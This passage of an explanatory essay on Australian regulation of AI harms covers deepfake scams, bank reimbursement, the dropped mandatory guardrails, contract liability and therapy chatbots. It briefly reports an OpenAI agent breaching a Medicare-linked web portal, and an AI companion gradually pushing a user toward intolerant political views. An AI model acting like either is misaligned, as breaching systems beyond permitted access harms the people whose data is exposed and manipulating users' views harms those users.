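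American scholars have approached the problem through the provider's duties. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would judge them by objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that earlier attempts to impose fiduciary duties on digital platforms failed because users did not really entrust the platforms with a defined task. Companies now market AI as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites that kind of trust. This argument gives some support to the duty of loyalty that Paterson and Maker raised as a possibility for digital assistants.

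For most purchases, section 28B will probably be more useful than undue influence. It does not require a relationship of trust, and the ACCC can enforce it, which matters because few people would go to court over $3,000. Undue influence may still matter for large gifts and for transactions that consumer law does not cover.

Neither rule deals well with harm that involves no transaction. Tech Policy Press describes an analysis that found significant gaps in British law. One of the cases it considered was an AI companion that gradually moved a user towards more intolerant political views. Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, passed on 25 November 2026, sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). The Act targets seriously harmful material and conduct, so it may do little about a companion that slowly makes its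 users more dependent on it.

### Recovering money after a deepfake investment scam

A retired teacher sees a social media advertisement in which a famous businessman recommends a trading scheme. The video is a deepfake, meaning an AI-made image, audio or video that falsely shows a real person saying or doing something. She follows the advertisement and transfers $40,000, which soon disappears. Lawyers call this an authorised push payment scam because the victim makes the payment herself.

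The scammer has committed fraud and probably breached section 18 too. But scammers tend to be anonymous or overseas, and often pass the money through "mule" accounts held by other people, so her claim against the scammer is probably worthless.

The platform is easier to find, but section 18 may not make it responsible for the video. It could rely on *Google v ACCC* and argue that the claims were the advertiser's, not its own. The ACCC set out to challenge this kind of defence in 2022, when it sued Meta over scam advertisements that used images of Australian public figures. Paterson and other University of Melbourne experts wrote in Pursuit about the regulator's attempt to dismantle "a key Big Tech defence tool". *AI Deepfakes on the Web*, a 2024 conference paper listed among Paterson's computer science publications, describes the challenges in its subtitle as "wicked", meaning that they have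 no single definitive solution.

The remaining possible source of compensation is the bank. The ePayments Code, which is voluntary and administered by ASIC, covers payments the customer did not authorise. In *Could a recent ruling change the game for scam victims?* (2024), Paterson and Nicola Howell discuss an HSBC customer, Mr T, who gave security codes to a scammer posing as the bank. The scammer took $47,178.54. HSBC argued that Mr T had disclosed the codes voluntarily, which would have ruled out compensation. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) disagreed because the scammer had manipulated him by creating a sense of crisis, and it ordered the bank to repay most of the loss.

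The teacher's position is weaker because she made the transfer herself, which puts it outside the code. AFCA can still award compensation if that is fair in all the circumstances, taking into account good industry practice and whether the bank responded to known scams. *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026) reports that AFCA has also been able to examine the role of the receiving bank since March 2026. Her chances are still uncertain. SBS reported that a 2023 ASIC review found banks stopped only 13 per cent of scam payments and reimbursed between 2 and 5 per cent of losses.

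Paterson and Howell read the HSBC decision as recognising that customers often cannot detect a sophisticated scam and so may not be acting voluntarily when they pay. This weakens the case for treating the two victims so differently, because a convincing video and an urgent text message can both deprive someone of a real choice, whoever sends the money.

### The Scams Prevention Framework and the British alternative

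The Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, will require banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to take steps to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. Most duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. From then on, AFCA will hear scam complaints against all three kinds of firm. Victims will also be able to sue for damages, and regulators can seek penalties of up to $50 million per contravention (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026).

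For the teacher, the main improvement is that the platform would have its own duties. If it had ignored earlier reports of the same video, she could seek compensation from it as well as from her bank. But she may not know which reports the platform ignored or which warning signs her bank missed. If AFCA leaves her to prove this, the framework will help her much less than it appears to.

In May 2026 the government proposed an exception for small losses, under which victims who lost less than $3,000 would receive compensation automatically (Baker McKenzie 2026). Consumer Action Law Centre's *'Unacceptable Harms'* called for a limit of $10,000, with the cost split among the firms involved, so that AFCA could concentrate on larger and more complicated cases. Scam complaints to AFCA had already risen by 12 per cent to 6,706 in 2025–26. The teacher's loss of $40,000 would be above both limits.

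Since 7 October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have had to reimburse victims of these scams up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The teacher would not have to prove that her bank had failed in a duty. Banks reimbursed £354.3 million, or about 61 per cent, of the £576.4 million that victims lost in 2025, according to industry figures cited by Payne Hicks Beach. That rate is far above Australia's in 2023, although the figures cover different years and types of scam.

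Guaranteed reimbursement may make customers less careful. British losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025, but we can't tell from one year's figures whether reimbursement was the cause. A clearer weakness is that the British rule makes banks pay for scams that often begin on social media. The UK government was still trying to strengthen the platforms' obligations in December 2026, when it backed proposed rules on fraudulent advertising, according to Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*.

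The Australian framework gives more firms a reason to stop scams, but victims are much more certain of a refund under the British rule. Australia could combine the two by having the bank repay the victim first and then recover a share from the platform. The lawyers Galvin and Kiley (2026) expect that victims will probably go straight to their bank without identifying the platform where the scam began, and this approach would also deal with that problem. Paterson returned to the choice of compensation model in a 2025 article, *Banks, Authorised Push Payment Scams and Models For Compensation*, which the University of Melbourne lists among the highlights of her work.

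### Celebrity images and sexual deepfakes

Legitimate businesses also make deepfakes. When Prince Harry and Meghan toured Australia in April 2026, dozens of businesses posted AI images of the couple visiting their premises. For the 9News report *The Fun Photos of Harry and Meghan*, Leach (2026) spoke to the owner of a Melbourne café whose post drew more than 800,000 views. He had meant it as a joke, but relatives rang from Canada, angry that he hadn't told them about the visit.

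Paterson told 9News that a café's AI-made images of celebrities could be misleading and might amount to fake endorsements. Obvious parody is an exception, but it has to be something "nobody would glance at and be confused" by. A prominent label saying the image is AI-made also helps, but not one hidden among the hashtags. The ACCC or the celebrities could take action. Her advice to businesses was "Don't risk it." That is sensible for a café with little to gain, although a court might well find that few reasonable people would believe some of these pictures. The owner later added a disclaimer.

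Consumer law offers victims of sexual deepfakes much less. The person who makes one is often not acting in trade or commerce, and the image can humiliate its subject even if everyone knows it is fake, so a disclaimer would not help. In a Pursuit article prompted by sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, Paterson argued that the law probably wouldn't protect Swift or other women, and that legal redress was hard to get. The Australian Parliament has since made it a federal crime to share such material without consent. A prosecution can punish the person responsible, but the victim still needs platforms to find and remove the copies.

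## Mandatory guardrails and the choice between new and existing law in Australia

Prosecutions over sexual deepfakes and most remedies under the ACL come after the harm. In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails, which were duties that would apply earlier, while firms were still building and testing their AI systems. The government dropped the proposal 15 months later, but Australians still disagree about whether AI needs its own law.

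### What the government proposed in 2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources put the proposal out for consultation in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The "overwhelming view" in an earlier consultation was that voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough for high-risk uses of AI. The department also noted that Australia has rules on how people develop gene and nuclear technologies but few on how they develop AI. It wanted to place duties on whoever could best prevent harm, whether that was the developer, which builds an AI system, or the deployer, which uses the system in its own product or service. Low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather, would stay free of new rules.

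Whether a system was high-risk would depend mainly on its intended and foreseeable uses. A firm would consider how severe and widespread the possible harm could be to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to particular groups, and to society and the economy. Software that ranks job applicants could qualify, because one flaw might shut thousands of people out of work. The guardrails would also apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them.

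Broad principles can cover new uses, but firms must then classify their own products. The European Union's AI Act lists many of the uses it treats as high-risk, which is more predictable, but legislators must keep the list up to date.

The table sets out the ten guardrails, with an example of what each might require for software that ranks job applicants.

| Guardrail | Possible requirement for hiring software |
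|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | The firm puts a named manager in charge and publishes how it will comply |
| 2. Risk management | The firm works out whom the software could disadvantage and reduces the risk |
| 3. Data governance and security | The developer checks whether its training data reflects past discrimination |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | The firm compares results for men and women before release and afterwards |
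| 5. Human oversight | A recruiter can understand a ranking and override it |
| 6. Informing users | The employer tells applicants that AI is assessing them |
| 7. Challenging outcomes | A rejected applicant can contest the result |
| 8. Openness along the supply chain | The developer tells the employer about the software's known weaknesses |
| 9. Record-keeping | The firm keeps its test results so that outsiders can check them |
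| 10. Conformity assessment | The firm demonstrates that the software meets the other guardrails |

Some of the guardrails respond to past failures. In Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*, a collection of expert reactions, the business researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila noted that people affected by Robodebt had lacked a process for challenging its results. In the same collection, the computer scientist Shaanan Cohney argued that the guardrails were so general that firms would hire an auditor to tick them off a spreadsheet without improving their products.

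Cohney's objection is strongest against duties that a firm can satisfy on paper, such as having a risk management process. It is weaker against testing, because an outsider could send hiring software pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and see whether the rankings change.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department proposed three legal options. Under one, Parliament could add the guardrails to existing regimes one at a time, so that the medical regulator would apply them to medical software and ASIC to financial products. This would use regulators who already know their industries, but it would leave out uses of AI that no existing regime covers.

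Parliament could instead pass framework legislation. A single Act would define high-risk AI and the guardrails, and amendments to other laws would let existing regulators enforce them. The definitions would be consistent, but enforcement would still depend on the scope of each regulator's powers.

The most ambitious option was an Australian AI Act covering the whole economy. It could fill the gaps between regulators, but a bank might then have to answer to both ASIC and a new AI regulator for the same lending software. The Australian Academy of Science preferred this option because it would provide consistency, and thought an independent regulator could help clarify the differences between industries.

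The same ten guardrails could have become law by any of these routes, so people could support them without supporting an AI Act.

### The expert group and Paterson's own position

Paterson was a member of the temporary expert group that worked on the proposal. The ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) credits the group with leading the proposal's development. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a smaller role, in which the group advised on options and the department also drew on earlier consultations and discussions across government. On either account, the proposals paper is a government document, so it is not evidence of Paterson's own views.

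Other members gave their views when the paper came out. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor, was pleased that the government recognised the need for responsible use. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, welcomed the guardrails but worried about how long they would take and about Australia's low investment in AI research. Paterson is not among the experts whose reactions Scimex collected.

She has written about the subject under her own name in *Regulating Generative AI in Australia*, a 2025 Oxford handbook chapter that the University of Melbourne lists among the highlights of her work. Her writing on consumer law suggests some sympathy for the first two routes. She thinks broad principles can adapt to AI, supports stronger duties where the risk is serious and people are vulnerable, and has warned that rules written for a particular technology quickly become outdated. But this is an inference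 from her views on consumer protection and robo-advice, and she could hold those views and still support an AI Act for the most dangerous systems.

### Voluntary standards and liability for AI services

When the government proposed the mandatory guardrails, it also released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with almost the same ten points. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body, condensed those points into its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, according to Legal 500. Lawyers call such documents soft law because nobody faces a penalty simply for ignoring them.

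Soft law can still affect who pays when something goes wrong. Paterson examines this in a 2026 chapter, *Liability and Limitation for AI Services*, and discussed similar issues in a lecture that May. According to the University of Melbourne's *Contractual Liability for AI Agents and Assistants* (2026), the lecture focused on contracts between businesses, such as a developer's contract with a firm that buys its chatbot. Paterson set out to show that contract law can deal with claims for compensation in a principled way, despite fears that AI's unusual features will defeat them. She also considered how government guidance might influence a firm's liability.

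Suppose a furniture retailer buys a chatbot that quotes the wrong delivery fee on 400 orders. The ACL requires the developer to provide its service with due care and skill. The retailer could argue that a careful developer would have tested the chatbot on delivery questions, and point to official guidance that recommends testing. The court would not have to follow the guidance, but could use it to decide what due care required. A voluntary standard could therefore gain some legal force without new legislation.

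Developers might use the guidance too, arguing that they had been careful because they had followed every step, even if the steps were too general to catch the fault. Cohney's worry about box-ticking therefore applies to soft law as well.

The lecture also considered whether firms can limit their liability by contract when the risk of error is inherent in the AI. A developer might reasonably say that every language model makes mistakes and that its low price reflects this, but the developer usually knows more about the error rate than the retailer and can do more to reduce it. The ACL already prevents a supplier of business services from excluding the guarantee of due care and skill, but the supplier can often limit the remedy to supplying the service again or paying for a replacement, unless that would be unfair to the customer. Supplying a corrected chatbot, for example, would not compensate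 the retailer for 400 wrong delivery fees.

Contract law can do little for people who have no contract, such as a job applicant who is unfairly rejected by an employer's software and has bought nothing from the employer or the developer. The applicant may have a claim under discrimination law, but would first have to suspect that the software was at fault. The guardrails on testing, informing users and challenging outcomes were meant for situations like this.

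### The Treasury review and the National AI Plan

In October 2025, the Australian Treasury found that the ACL was generally well adapted to AI. It based this partly on its conclusion that Australian consumers of AI products had similar protection to those in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore, and in some cases better. It also found no need to give the ACCC new powers specifically for AI.

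Some participants in the review argued that small firms would avoid AI if they were liable for every hallucination, even when they had done nothing wrong. The Treasury replied that a business must make sure its technology is fit for purpose, and saw no reason to reconsider strict liability under section 18.

The Treasury was less demanding about what businesses leave out. A shop's chatbot need not mention that a rival sells the same fridge for less, unless the shop lets customers expect a comparison of the whole market. The Treasury accepted that customers may struggle to prove that an AI system misled them by omission, but thought they should still have to prove it.

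One submission proposed using the ACL's product safety powers to make the Voluntary AI Safety Standard compulsory. That would have added something like the guardrails to existing law, at least for consumer goods, but the Treasury did not support a new AI standard at that point.

The review covered only whether consumer law could handle AI. The vast majority of participants opposed expanding the ACL to matters such as discrimination and privacy, which other laws cover. The review's favourable finding is therefore little evidence on whether Australia needed guardrails for hiring software.

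On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, which contained neither an AI Act nor the mandatory guardrails. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Plan relies on "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks", supplemented by guidance and standards for particular industries. The government also promised about $30 million for an AI Safety Institute to advise on risks. Paterson does not appear to have commented publicly on the Plan.

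### The case for existing law and the case for new rules

Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the Plan in Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025). She argued that building on existing law would help avoid the gaps and overlaps that often accompany laws for new technologies. She did not rule out AI-specific laws, but wanted the government to identify the gaps first. Javaan Chahl, an engineer, was also cautious about such laws because he thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. Daswin De Silva, a critic of the Plan, noted that its approach matched what DIGI, a technology industry group, had been asking for.

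Walsh, the former expert group member, asked why the government had backtracked. He argued that Australia does not let drug companies regulate themselves, and that technology can do just as much damage to mental health. Digital Rights Watch, an advocacy group, has also wanted dedicated rules that apply before people are harmed. Dana McKay, who researches interactive technology, was glad that technology companies would have to obey the same laws as everyone else, but feared that the people with the least technical knowledge would have to prove that AI had harmed them.

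Others doubted that the government would update the existing laws. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, in *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*, listed a backlog of reforms that included privacy, consumer protection and automated government decisions. Bello y Villarino and Fraser, in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, complained that courts, businesses and individuals would have to work out for themselves how old laws applied. Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told Scimex that amending existing law was "simply unlikely".

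Nicholls was too pessimistic about two of the reforms he mentioned, the unfair trading prohibition and the digital duty of care, which Parliament passed in 2026. But the government had announced both in late 2024, and the unfair trading prohibition will not start until July 2027. If a relatively simple change to consumer law takes almost three years, adding guardrails to a dozen regimes separately could take much longer.

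The debate often confuses the question of which statute should contain a rule with the question of whether the rule should apply before or after harm. Parliament could amend discrimination law to require employers to test hiring software, without passing an AI Act. This would suit Selvadurai's preference for building on existing law and answer part of McKay's concern, because employers would have to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The Plan's critics therefore have a stronger case when they object to the loss of the guardrails than when they object to the lack of a separate Act.

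### Policy after the Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach did not become public until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister had called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

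A parliamentary committee already examining AI sent the prime minister its early advice in October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies that train models in Australia to give security agencies early access to those models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

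The committee's final report, in November, made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* mentions a new safety regulator among them. The government is free to reject the recommendations. Paterson does not appear to have commented publicly on the breach or the report.

The breach is a stronger argument for new duties than most consumer cases are. The people whose data the portal handled were not OpenAI's customers in this matter, so refunds and consumer guarantees would not help them. A duty to report incidents promptly would have directly addressed the delay. The 2024 guardrails might also have helped, since they would have required developers to test and monitor general-purpose models, although more testing might not have prevented this breach.

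Consumer law will still matter for other kinds of agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the ACCC told the committee that agents which shop and transact for consumers are a key focus of its work.

### Therapy chatbots and networks of regulators

In *AI Mental Health Support and the Case for Distributed Networked Regulation*, Paterson (2026) considers AI mental health support, which no single regulator covers. Companies sell therapy chatbots directly to the public, although researchers have yet to establish whether they are safe and effective. Growing numbers of people also seek support from AI companions and general-purpose chatbots, which reports have linked to cases of self-harm. Paterson argues that no single body of law could respond effectively and acceptably to all of these products, and makes the case for distributed networks of regulation.

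Consumer law can deal with exaggerated claims. The therapy app Youper, for example, advertises that Stanford researchers have proved it clinically effective, and the ACCC could act if such a claim were misleading. But a company can avoid liability for exaggeration by promising less. Headspace told CHOICE, for the article *Should you trust an AI chatbot with your mental health?*, that its chatbot, Ebb, was a "sub-clinical support tool" and not a therapy chatbot. A modestly advertised product can still be unsafe. Paterson told CHOICE that untested apps could harm users or take their money for very little benefit.

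Safety is more naturally a matter for the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical devices. According to the International Bar Association's *AI and mental health services*, software built on a language model may need TGA approval if it has a medical purpose, and a developer that builds such a product counts as its manufacturer. But Piers Gooding, a legal academic at La Trobe University, told CHOICE that the TGA seemed to exempt therapy chatbots that follow established cognitive behavioural therapy, offer no experimental treatment and make no diagnoses.

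This exemption makes sense for an app that leads users through fixed exercises, but it is harder to justify for a generative chatbot, which can depart from the approved method mid-conversation. Gooding wanted to end the exemption for chatbots, but warned that heavy-handed regulation might not serve consumers best. The TGA told CHOICE that it was reviewing the exemptions and had received no complaints about therapy chatbots. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, because a distressed user is unlikely to think of complaining to a medical device regulator.

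Compensation would be uncertain too, because the statutory definition of personal injury excludes mental harm that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. The Australian Treasury cites an argument that courts could still compensate for such harm in a suitable case, but no court has yet applied the ACL's rules on unsafe goods to psychological harm. Privacy law is also important because users tell these apps things they might not tell their families. In *Data Privacy and Consumer Protection Practices*, Paterson and Ananthapadmanaban (2023) examined how openly mental health and mindfulness apps disclose their use of personal data.

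General-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into this system. CHOICE interviewed a woman it called Sarah, who began using ChatGPT between appointments with her psychologist and kept using it after they ended. A chatbot may have no medical purpose for the TGA to regulate if its developer does not present it as a treatment, even if many people use it as Sarah does. The Digital Duty of Care Act may cover some of the most serious dangers, such as encouragement of self-harm.

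In a network of regulators, a complaint about any of these products could start several inquiries. If a user told the ACCC that a chatbot had falsely claimed clinical approval, the ACCC could investigate the advertising and alert the TGA to a possible safety problem. The privacy regulator could check what happened to the user's conversations, and the online safety regulator could look at how the chatbot responds to people in crisis. Each would contribute expertise that the others lack. Regulators could also regulate a breathing exercise app more lightly than a chatbot that talks to suicidal users.

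Each regulator in a network may expect another to act. The network would need a lead regulator for each type of product, legal authority to share confidential information, and a single place for users to complain. It would also have only the powers its members have. If the TGA's exemption applies and no other regulator can require testing before release, the network can't require it either. A network for therapy chatbots may therefore need at least the testing guardrail that the government dropped in 2025.
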